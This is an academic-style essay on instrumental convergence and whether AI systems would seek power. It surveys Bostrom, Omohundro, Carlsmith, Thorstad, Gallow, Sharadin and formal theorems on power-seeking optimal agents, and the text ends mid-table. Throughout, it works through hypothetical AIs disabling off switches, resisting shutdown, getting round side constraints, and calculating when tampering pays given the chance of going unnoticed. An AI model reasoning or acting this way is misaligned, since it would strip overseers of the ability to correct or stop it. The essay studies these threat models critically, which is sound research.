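# Instrumental convergence as an argument that AI is dangerous even when it pursues its goals imperfectly

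## What is the argument, and what does imperfect pursuit mean?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek many of the same means. Someone trying to cure a disease and someone trying to win an election both need money, time and allies, and both need to stay alive. Researchers who worry about advanced AI use this idea to argue that a capable system could be dangerous almost whatever its designers ask it to do, because staying switched on, holding resources and keeping people from interfering would help with nearly any task.

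The argument starts by distinguishing final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help with a final goal. An agent "wants" an outcome here if it picks its actions by how well they bring that outcome about, whether or not it has feelings. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the standard illustration in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). A robot's only final goal is to fetch coffee, and nobody has built any wish to survive into it. But the robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, so survival becomes an instrumental goal, and the robot has a reason to disable its off switch or stop anyone who might press it.

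### From chess robots to power

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early and influential case for the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His favourite example was a chess robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he pointed out that the robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, so by its own scoring it should resist being turned off. More computing power would improve its play, which gives it a reason to break into other machines. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that money would buy chess books and tutors, which gives the robot a motive to rob banks. Its designers were thinking about chess, so they included nothing in its scoring that counts against theft or murder.

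The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual wording. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, claimed that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations. From this he inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, a further step that critics dispute. These are convergent instrumental goals, and Bostrom listed five:

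- Self-preservation. An agent that still exists later can still work on its goal.
- Goal preservation. An agent that keeps its present final goal is more likely to achieve it than one whose goal somebody has rewritten.
- Cognitive enhancement, meaning better reasoning and more information.
- Better technology, which turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- Resources, such as matter, energy, space and time.

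Bostrom qualified nearly every item. An agent might change its own goal to make its promises credible to others. It might not need more intelligence if it can consult a reliable expert. An agent that can't expand easily, or that has equally strong rivals, may use up more resources by expanding than it gains. His strongest claims concern a superintelligence (a system far beyond human reasoning ability) with no serious competitor and very advanced technology. Such an agent needs less and less effort to acquire more resources, so even small benefits justify acquiring them.

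Neither author emphasized the word "power". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that later writers introduced it as a common heading. The heading fits because an agent that survives keeps some ability to affect the world, and resources, information and intelligence all extend that ability. Power in this sense is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Control over people is one form of it, and the form that matters for the danger, but an agent can have power without ruling over anyone.

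### Expected utility, in one cup of coffee

Most formal versions of the argument describe the AI as an expected utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value according to its own values. Suppose the coffee robot assigns a value of 1 to delivering the coffee and 0 to everything else. If it sets off at once, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone switches it off on the way, so the plan is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. If it first disables the switch, the delay creates a 1 per cent chance that the café closes before the robot arrives. That plan is worth 0.99, so the maximiser disables the switch.

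As Tarsney stresses, expected utility maximisation is an assumption about how an agent pursues its goals, not which goals it has. It is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, cruel or kind. It is still a strong assumption, and Omohundro defended it by claiming that other people can exploit any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility.

The result also depends on how risky tampering is. If disabling the switch carried a 15 per cent chance that the owner would notice and scrap the machine, the second plan would be worth about 0.84, and the same robot with the same goal would leave the switch alone. Russell and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued over this in a 2019 online exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy problem in which the robot's only reward comes from coffee, a human has some chance,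 however small, of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal robot presses the button. Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. Russell answered that in the problem as he had defined it, pressing the button carries no penalty. His example shows that an agent needs no instinct for survival or domination to act against people, but it doesn't show how often an agent outside the toy problem could do so with little or no penalty.

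### Why clever agents might have bad goals

Convergence by itself implies that an agent has reason to gain power, but not what the agent will do with it. A system that cared about people might gather resources to build hospitals, and would stop wherever the gathering began to hurt someone. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not guarantee that a system will care about people. In Bostrom's formulation, more or less any final goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A brilliant planner could in principle care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island.

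Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, discuss an objection from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who accept the thesis if intelligence means only skill at planning. But Müller and Cannon argue that an AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that includes reflecting on its own goals, and that such an AI would seek ethical coherence and might drop a monstrous aim. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have endangered large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. That reply seems sufficient, because the danger argument requires only that reflection not reliably lead an AI to drop such aims.

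A different weakness is harder to dismiss. Orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible, so it gives no reason to expect an AI with a goal like counting sand. The danger argument therefore adds a premise that Tarsney calls alignment difficulty, which is that it is hard to give an AI the goals its designers intend, or at least hard to be confident of having done so before putting it to work. Tarsney is unsure whether this will turn out to be true. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a related point, also in the survey by Bales and colleagues. Training data, engineering limits and human intentions will all shape the goals that future systems actually have, so we may learn little about those goals from a fact about most possible ones.

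### The argument in steps

Put together, the reasoning from having a goal to harming people runs roughly as follows.

1. An AI system has a final goal about the world, and it chooses plans by how well they serve that goal.
2. Power would help with that goal, as it would with most goals.
3. The system is intelligent enough to work this out, and it seeks power.
4. Its final goals give people's lives and freedom too little weight to hold it back.
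5. People are in the way. They can switch the system off or change its goal, and they own things it could use.
6. The system is capable enough to prevail.
7. People permanently lose control over their future, and this is a catastrophe.

Orthogonality makes step 4 possible, and alignment difficulty is supposed to make it likely enough to worry about. For step 6, Bales and colleagues list three routes: the system might be far more capable than any human, a very large number of copies might cooperate, or people might voluntarily hand over power because the systems are useful. In step 7, the harm could be the loss of control itself, what the system then does with the world, or the means it used to gain control.

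*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) reproduces a longer version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It starts with two earlier premises: that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful systems that act as agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. It also makes explicit that the power-seeking must grow to the scale of humanity as a whole. This is a large extra requirement, because many agents seek a little power without harming anyone.

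### Falling short of the single-minded maximiser

The coffee robot that disables its off switch has one goal, calculates correctly, and will do anything to achieve that goal. Real systems make mistakes, and their designers give them more than one goal. Defenders of the argument say that it does not depend on a system pursuing a goal perfectly or exclusively. Imperfect pursuit means pursuing a goal with errors, with limited effort, or only up to a point. Non-exclusive pursuit means pursuing a goal alongside other goals, or within rules that limit the means. These are separate claims because a system can have many goals and pursue them without error, or have only one and make mistakes in pursuing it.

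Errors are the easiest caveat for defenders to answer. Suppose the robot puts the risk of a shutdown at 3 per cent instead of 10. Setting off at once now looks worth 0.97, but disabling the switch still looks worth 0.99, so the robot still disables it. Its estimate would have to fall below 1 per cent to change its choice. Where power helps by a wide margin, an agent can be quite wrong about the details and still see that it helps. But other errors would keep the robot from disabling the switch. It may never think of the switch, or it may break its arm trying to reach it. Bostrom ties his prediction to intelligence for this reason, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals. The thesis therefore predicts least about the systems that make the most mistakes.

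Stopping at good enough is a harder case. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, argued in the same debate that the robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee, and then anyone can turn it off. Defenders can answer that the time before delivery is dangerous enough. They can also use Bostrom's example of an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep counting and testing them, and each check slightly raises its confidence that it has met the goal. If nothing else it could do has higher expected utility, it keeps checking and gathering resources for more checks. A coffee robot could likewise keep guarding the cup it has delivered.

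Bostrom's agent has a modest goal but pursues it as far as it can. A satisficer, by contrast, accepts any option that is good enough. If the coffee robot accepts any plan with at least an 85 per cent chance of success, both of its plans pass, and its goal gives it no reason to prefer tampering. Defenders of the argument can then say only that nothing rules tampering out. If the robot requires at least a 95 per cent chance, only the tampering plan passes.

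Telling the robot to keep the kitchen clean as well gives it another reason to protect itself, because a robot that is switched off cleans nothing. Many added goals work this way, which is why defenders do not think that a longer list of goals makes a system safe. The exception is a goal that the tampering would damage, such as preserving the owner's ability to stop the machine. Thorstad observes that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Omohundro agreed in principle, since he expected the drives to do harm unless designers countered them with "prosocial terms". Defenders see a practical problem with this, which Richard Mallah, another participant in the 2019 debate, described as there being too many caveats to write each one into an objective. Given this caveat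 about added goals, the argument holds only if the AI cares too little about the right things, which is step 4 of the argument.

The remaining option is a side constraint, a rule that forbids an action however useful it would be, such as "never touch your off switch". Omohundro expected an intelligent system to treat such barriers as problems to solve. If a constraint stops it from rewriting its own code, it may build another agent to do so. Likewise, the coffee robot leaves its switch alone but locks the kitchen door. LeCun thought this absurdly pessimistic, like worrying about cars without brakes, because designers would include safeguards and add more when they saw bad behaviour. Russell pointed to Facebook, which had optimised for clicks for years on a platform reaching billions of people before changing course. This example shows that competent people do install bad objectives, but not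 that a system will look for loopholes in a rule. A robot that accepts the point of the rule has no motive to look for them.

Defenders concede that the thesis describes defaults and allows exceptions. Seeking power is the convergent choice only if it beats the other available plans, not just inaction. An agent whose task needs only a bounded effort in a bounded place, and which also counts side effects against its plans, would take roughly what the task requires and no more. Defenders claim that engineers would have to build such an agent on purpose, and that where they failed, the usual incentives to seek power would return.

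*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out one exception in detail. Its robot maximises a human's expected utility but is unsure what she wants. Suppose its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. Proposing the plan and leaving the switch working is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because a human who knows her own interests will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The robot therefore keeps the switch because of the content of its single final goal, not because it makes errors or obeys a rule. The incentive shrinks towards nothing as the robot grows certain of what she wants, and it can reverse if she is bad at judging. The paper's example is a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a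 toddler on board.

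## If power would be useful to an AI, does it follow that the AI will seek it?

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom writes that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, "implying that" many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad treats these as two separate claims, because someone can accept that a thing is useful and still doubt that an agent will pursue it.

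Applied to power, the two halves become the usefulness claim, that power would help with most final goals, and the pursuit claim, that many intelligent agents would in fact seek power. Thorstad calls these Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. He adds Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, or the catastrophe claim, that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The danger argument needs the catastrophe claim, which is stronger than the pursuit claim because it also specifies how much power the agents would seek.

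It is easy to accept that power would be useful to an AI. In a 2023 criticism, quoted in a comment on Carlsmith's post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Thorstad remarked that even toddlers and toads would be better placed to achieve their goals if they controlled more resources. It doesn't follow that a toad is disposed to try to disempower humanity. Yet Thorstad finds that several recent papers define instrumental convergence as a claim about usefulness alone. Bales and colleagues, for instance, define it as the claim that acquiring resources, improving oneself and resisting shutdown are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Accepting that definition doesn't commit a reader to any prediction about what an AI will do.

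### Having a fortune and trying to make one

Something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends. But he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he would probably fail anyway. Whether it is rational for an agent to pursue something depends on what trying would require, how likely it is to succeed, what happens if it fails, and what else it could do with its time.

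Gallow, a philosopher who works on decision theory, thinks the word "incentivised" often obscures this difference in informal arguments. Saying that a superintelligent AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources may mean either that the AI would benefit from having them or that it would be rational for the AI to seek them. The first claim is easier to defend, but we can predict the AI's behaviour only from the second.

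Definitions of power can also hide the difference between power being useful and an AI seeking it. Tarsney quotes Carlsmith's remark that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Gallow agrees that this is true on some definitions, such as the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up. But birthday candles are also useful if you give up nothing to have them, and nobody predicts that superintelligent robots will hoard candles. If power instead means having more options, it is doubtful that power is even useful, since more options take longer to consider and other people may resent whoever has them. This report defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Power in that sense is plausibly useful for most goals, but the definition leaves open what an AI would have to give up to get it.

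### When trying pays

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to make a bid for power, and measure every result against what the agent would get by not trying. Let p be its chance of success, G what it gains if it succeeds, and L what it loses if it fails. Let C be the downsides of trying that it bears either way, including time, materials, and anything it dislikes about the act itself, such as having to deceive someone.

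Success contributes p × G to the expected value of trying. Failure takes away (1 − p) × L, and the costs take away C whatever happens. So seeking power pays when

pG − (1 − p)L − C > 0.

Under this cost-benefit condition, p must exceed (L + C) / (G + L). With G = 100, L = 50 and C = 5, the threshold is 55/150, or about 37 per cent. This simple illustration assumes one attempt, two outcomes and an agent that maximises expected value. Real bids for power can partly succeed, or fail without anyone noticing.

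In the coffee robot example, the robot has a 0.90 chance of delivering the coffee if it sets off without tampering and a 0.99 chance if it disables its switch first, but the chance drops to zero if the owner notices the tampering and scraps it. G is therefore only 0.09, while L is 0.90. If tampering has no other drawbacks, the robot needs about a 91 per cent chance of going unnoticed before tampering improves its chance of delivering the coffee. If setting off without tampering gave it only a 50 per cent chance, G would rise to 0.49, L would fall to 0.50, and the robot would tamper if its chance of going unnoticed were above about 51 per cent. An agent that is already doing well has less to gain from power and more to lose if it tries to get it and fails, so one agent may seek power when another with the same goal would not.

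Carlsmith, who defends a version of the danger argument, considers nearly the same factors in an essay of February 2025, though he gives no formula. He asks how satisfied the AI is with its best option that doesn't involve seizing power, how much it wants what success would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how much it dislikes failing, and how likely it is to succeed. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she does, she must go on the run under a new identity, so G is what $10 million would be worth to her as a fugitive, which may be much less than it would be worth otherwise. L includes prison, and C includes her reluctance to lie and steal. With a 50% chance of success, the condition reduces to G − L > 2C. Like almost anyone, she has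 some incentive to steal the money, but that doesn't determine whether she will.

Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. In that case p is 1, so L drops out and the condition is simply G > C. The money would be useful to him, but his scruples make C larger than G. He admits that he sometimes bends these scruples, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a great gain. His example is therefore evidence against the view that people leave banks alone only because they expect to get caught.

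The claim that power is useful concerns whether it would serve each goal taken separately, while the claim that an AI will seek power concerns an agent, which may have many conflicting goals. For example, money can serve most of Thorstad's goals, but robbing a bank to get it would conflict with his other goals.

The condition also gives a way to sort the caveats about imperfect and non-exclusive pursuit, because they act on different terms:

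- Errors lower p. If an agent's mistakes cut its chance of success from 45 to 30 per cent, then in the numerical example trying no longer pays. What guides its choice, though, is its own estimate of p, so an agent that overrates itself may try anyway.
- Modest wants lower G. If an agent has little use for more than it already has, and G is 20 instead of 100, p must exceed about 79 per cent.
- Other goals and rules raise C, where seeking power would offend them. Raising C from 5 to 40 lifts the threshold from 37 to 60 per cent. Once C is as large as G, no chance of success is high enough. A rule that the agent will never break works like an unlimited C.

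Other goals don't always weigh against seeking power, since a goal that power would serve adds to G. But none of these caveats changes the claim that power would be useful, even to an agent that makes mistakes, wants little and keeps its promises. So defenders can be right that instrumental convergence survives all the caveats, even if critics are right that the prediction that AI will seek power does not. The two sides are often talking about different halves of Bostrom's sentence.

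### What does it take to promote a goal?

The condition assumes we know what it means for an act to serve a goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the danger argument depends on this notion and that no account philosophers have of it would make the argument work. He starts from the widely held view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if, and only if, doing it "promotes" one of the agent's goals. If I want to stay dry, I have a reason to open my umbrella, unless it is full of holes. To show that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources, Bostrom therefore needs the premise that acquiring them promotes almost any goal. Sharadin thinks this premise seems obvious only because nobody has spelled out what "promotes" means.

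The natural proposal is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but we then have to specify the baseline for comparison. Sharadin tests the available baselines using the example of a job-seeker named Artie.

Suppose an action promotes a goal only if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. Artie has applied for a job at Princeton, the department has already decided to hire him, and any further message from him would lose him the job. He will get the job only if he does nothing. Yet doing nothing can't count as promoting his goal, because it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

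Comparing an act with not doing it also fails as a test of whether the act promotes a goal. Suppose Artie will get the job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean, and if he doesn't write to one he will write to the other. By this test, writing to the head doesn't promote his goal, even though it guarantees him the job, because he would otherwise have got the job by writing to the dean.

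A third baseline is the chance of success just before the act. Artie now wants tenure. He will probably publish regularly, which would give him a 95 per cent chance. He may instead publish only now and then, which would give him a 75 per cent chance, and there is a small possibility that he will publish nothing and have almost no chance. His chance beforehand is the average of these, weighted by how likely he is to do each, which is about 91 per cent. If he then publishes now and then, his chance falls from 91 to 75 per cent, so the account absurdly implies that publishing papers works against getting tenure.

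Sharadin's preferred repair is to drop the single baseline and always compare one act with another. Publishing occasionally promotes getting tenure compared with publishing nothing, but not compared with publishing regularly. This solves all of Artie's problems, but it changes the danger argument, because we must now state in the premise what the agent would otherwise do.

The premise is plausible for nearly every goal if the alternative to extreme resources is none at all. It is also harmless, because agents seldom face that choice. Sharadin compares it to the claim that a man called Brett has a reason, almost whatever he wants, to cook and eat people rather than poison. This is true of nearly everybody, and alarming only if Brett will have to choose between those options. Sharadin suggests, half in jest, that a basic income for AI systems would keep them from ever facing a choice between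 extreme resources and none.

If the argument compares having vast resources with having a moderate amount, its conclusion would be worrying, but Sharadin says the premise that vast resources are more useful is false for many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now does just as well with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to belong to the middle class does worse with the million.

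He also considers an account that doesn't rely on probability, in which an act promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If an agent's goal is to count all the sand on a beach, each grain it counts brings it closer. Owning a power station doesn't add to the count, so on this account it doesn't promote the goal. It might make the agent more likely to finish, but treating that as promotion brings back probabilities and the problem of what to compare them with.

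Sharadin's examples are weakest when the goal is open-ended. An agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible can always use another computer. He replies that nobody has shown such goals to be common among those an AI might have. He adds that even when having extreme resources is better than having moderate ones, pursuing them may not be, because the larger pursuit is harder and can fail in worse ways. For example, he would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them.

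Defenders can accept all of this, since the cost-benefit condition already compares trying with not trying. They can adopt Sharadin's repair and still argue that the comparison favours power for many goals. The gum example is also less general than it looks, largely because "right now" leaves no time to get rich first. For someone who must be sure of having gum every day for the next fifty years, a larger reserve would probably raise the chance of success a little. Sharadin does establish that the claim "power promotes almost any goal" is incomplete until someone names the alternative. His target is also, in one respect, more basic than the pursuit claim, because he asks whether almost every agent has any reason at all to acquire extreme resources, not how strong that reason would be. An agent could have such a reason and still have better reasons to do something else.

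### Does greater capability make power cheap?

The defenders' main reply is that the human examples mislead, because power is hard for people to gain and would not be for a superintelligence. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives an example. Few people devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, since for most of them the returns to the effort are too low, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The gain is about the same, but p has risen from tiny to nearly 1 and C has fallen to the effort of a short walk. If greater capability makes power that easy to gain, then agents that find power useful will usually seek it.

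From the beginning, Bostrom listed reasons why even a superintelligence without rivals might decline to develop a technology: it might have no use for it, development might take too many resources, or the technology might threaten the superintelligence's stability. He still expects resources to become easier to acquire through space travel, because a superintelligence that can build a self-copying probe needs only one successful launch, after which the copies do the remaining work of reaching resources.

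Carlsmith's 2025 essay considers an extreme case, an AI that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. The risk of failure hardly matters to this AI because it will almost certainly succeed. If it dislikes particular acts, it can choose a route that avoids them. So p is close to 1 and C is close to 0, and the condition requires little more than a positive G. In this case, the usefulness claim comes very close to implying the pursuit claim.

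Even then, G has to be positive for the kind of takeover that is available. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith imagines someone who would gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but can take it over only by bombing it to ruins. Another of his characters wants to spend the week with their family and make one paperclip. World domination would let them check the paperclip again and again, but would take a month away from home. A commenter on the post adds that as takeover gets easier, its advantage over trading and getting rich legally may shrink along with its downsides. If the advantage shrinks faster, the AI still has no reason to try. Another commenter expects AI systems to share almost none of our values, and so to see almost no value in any arrangement that leaves people in charge. If that is right, G is large, L is small, and the first commenter is too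 optimistic. The two commenters disagree about what AI systems will want, and knowing that power would be useful to an AI doesn't settle that.

Gallow makes a similar point against the whole reply. People have told him in conversation that gaining resources will have much lower costs for a superintelligence. He answers that a cost is something you don't want, so anyone who calls the costs low for an AI is already assuming something about its desires. The orthogonality thesis implies that we can't infer those desires from the AI's intelligence, so someone who accepts it can't conclude by reasoning alone that costs fall as intelligence rises. Suppose a superintelligence wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Any time it spends improving its mind or gathering resources it doesn't need delays the milk, and delay is the only thing this agent counts as a cost.

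This answer is right about some of the terms and wrong about others. The chance of success, p, depends on skill and circumstances, and a better planner will tend to have a higher p whatever it wants. A more skilled agent also spends less time and material on a given bid for power, leaving more for most other purposes. But skill doesn't reduce an agent's dislike of what the bid involves. Carlsmith replies that a capable AI can find a route around its scruples. This works for a narrow scruple, such as never telling a lie, but much less well if the AI dislikes people losing control of their future, because every takeover has that result.

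Gallow's caution also applies to critics, who can't assume without evidence that an AI would have to sacrifice much for power or would find it distasteful. He tests the pursuit claim with a formal model in which desires are random, but Thorstad's scruples about banks are not random, and neither are the goals that developers try to train into an AI. In the comments on his post, Carlsmith himself now says that he doesn't see a very clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking from systems that couldn't take over easily. He sees a list of difficulties in controlling what an AI wants and can do, and he worries more as takeover gets easier. He also concedes that the discussion of instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of his 2021 report.

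## What has been proved about agents that optimise perfectly?

Several researchers have tried to strengthen the case for the pursuit claim by proving results about an ideal agent, which never makes a mistake in working out what serves its goal. Since nobody knows what goals future AI systems will have, most of these researchers ask what such an agent would do if its goal were chosen at random.

Suppose an AI can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Suppose also that its goal gives each of the four outcomes an independent random value between 0 and 1. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best one. Three of the four require the AI to stay on, so staying on is its best choice with probability three-quarters, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

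The AI also does better on average by staying on. The chance that n random values all fall below some number x is xⁿ, so the best of them averages n/(n + 1). An AI that stays on can therefore expect 3/4, compared with 1/2 if it lets someone switch it off. Extra outcomes soon add little. A fourth would raise the average from 0.75 to 0.80, but a hundredth would add only about 0.0001.

In this example the AI loses nothing by staying on, and the result depends on that. If the AI loses 0.25 on the same scale by resisting shutdown, resisting is the better choice for only about half of all random goals. If it loses 0.5, the share falls to about 27 per cent. The cost-benefit condition therefore still applies when the goals are random.

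### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues developed this kind of counting into a general theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). They wanted to clarify a dispute with critics such as LeCun and Zador, who suspected that people worried about power-seeking AI were attributing human instincts to machines.

The theory describes the world as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where programmers train a system by rewarding it. The world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to another state (perhaps with some randomness), and collects that state's reward. A policy is a rule for picking an action in every state. The discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the next state's reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost as much as the next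 one. An optimal policy collects the highest possible discounted total, and Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. In symbols,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in state s and V*(s, γ) is the total that an optimal agent collects if it starts there. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front turns a total into something like a reward per step. This is close to power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, except that it measures the range by how much value the agent could get out of it.

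With random rewards between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random value. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states for good has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random values. Turner and colleagues also work out a case in between, where the agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state but can't remain there. If the neighbouring state has the higher reward, the agent can get that reward only every other step. In this case the power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as the agent becomes more patient.

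Power defined this way depends on which reward functions go into the average. If every one of them rewarded only being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore need a meaning for "most reward functions" that doesn't depend on picking a favourable set. They take any reward function and list every way of assigning its rewards to different states. Suppose the four outcomes in the shutdown example are worth 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the 24 ways to assign these values, 6 put the 0.9 on shutdown and the other 18 favour staying on. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever one you start from, at least as many rearrangements support it as oppose it. This is a little weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because it allows ties. Turner and colleagues prove separately when the two counts must be unequal for at least some reward functions.

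One of their two main theorems is about keeping options open. Suppose an agent must go left or right, and each direction leads to a part of the world that it can reach only through this choice. Suppose also that the right side contains a copy of the left side, so that everything the agent could do on the left has a counterpart on the right, plus something extra. Then most reward functions make it optimal to go right, and going right also leads to more power. The proof starts with any reward function that makes left strictly better and exchanges the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies on the right, which makes right strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour right as favour left.

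The other theorem covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward, so only where they end up matters. These agents tend to end up in whichever part of the world has more places, or loops of places, where they could stay forever. Shutdown is a single place with no way out, so avoiding it is best for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, keeping the maze and the ghosts but replacing the usual score with an arbitrary one. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one final screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other endings. Staying alive is therefore best under most ways of scoring the game, even though hardly any resemble the real score.

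The theorems are narrower than the paper's title suggests. The options theorem requires a kind of copying that is hard to find in realistic environments. The long-run theorem is easier to apply, but it predicts only where an agent settles, not the route it takes to get there. A robot that tends not to stay forever on a particular spot in a room may still walk across that spot. Seeking power can even be a detour for most reward functions, because "most" refers to the number of reward functions for which a route is better, while POWER averages how much reward the agent could gain under each one. A few reward functions with very large gains can raise the average without changing the count.

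The theorems also don't cover the parts of the argument that matter most to whether AI is dangerous. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They add that they don't yet understand formally when a power-seeking agent would take power from others. Thorstad objects that, by their definition, an agent seeks power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales. He thinks they have shown at most that agents will avoid shutdown. Avoiding shutdown would matter a great deal if an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, but it isn't evidence that an AI would try.

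These results concern agents that choose perfectly and can see the whole state of the world. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the counting argument to other kinds of decision-maker in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

### Taking what the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves an earlier result without using random goals. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent's goal is the sum of the values it assigns to the state of each region. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, which might be where people live. If it can extract more resources there than it uses in extracting them, and those resources let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy involves taking them.

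The same holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there. This is the cost-benefit condition with success guaranteed, so only G and C remain. In the paper's toy universe, each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent wants 1s, but changing a 0 into a 1 takes energy, which the agent gets by permanently destroying other digits. If enough 0s elsewhere still need changing, it destroys every digit, or every digit but one, in the region it doesn't care about.

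Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who expect a superintelligence to leave us alone because there is so much energy in space. A maximiser has no reason to choose between the asteroids and the Earth if it can profitably use both. It would trade with people too, but only while trading brought in more than taking things by force. These conclusions follow from the assumptions, but one assumption is that the agent finds the best possible strategy every time, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit is close to assuming that it knows everything. Their agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model would need an extra rule before the agent could lose its abilities or die. The theorem therefore covers resistance to the agent only if the resources required for each action already include what it takes to overcome that resistance.

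### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney wanted a result that made fewer assumptions about the world and didn't require rewards that add up over time or regions that the agent values separately. His agent moves through a decision tree, a branching series of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes. A lottery is a set of probabilities for the outcomes, such as a 70 per cent chance of one and a 30 per cent chance of another. From any point in the tree, each strategy the agent could follow gives it one lottery. For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it has a larger set of lotteries to choose from.

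He then defines a random agent as one that maximises expected utility and whose goals come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the values of any outcomes doesn't change how likely a goal is, every range of possible goals has a nonzero probability, and the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero. He doesn't assume that the values are independent or evenly spread, so his results cover many more cases than the n/(n + 1) formula does.

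Now give this agent a choice between two positions, one of which ranks higher for power. Tarsney calls the ranking weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case this has to hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions. He tests four ways of comparing two positions, A and B:

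| Relation | A gives more power than B if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | It is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie inside A's set, away from the edge | It chooses A with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | after relabelling outcomes, A offers everything B does, and more | It is at least as likely to choose A |
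| Permuted interiority | after relabelling outcomes, B's lotteries lie inside A's set, away from the edge | It is more likely to choose A |

Under inclusion, the agent can do anything from A that it could do from B, and for some goals one of A's extra lotteries is better than anything at B. Other goals have no use for the extra lotteries, so the agent isn't certain to prefer A. Under interiority, A expands the agent's choices in every direction. Whatever its goal, the agent can take the best lottery available at B and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it always gains. Money, energy and computing power would count as power in this sense if they raised the agent's chances of success whatever its goal.

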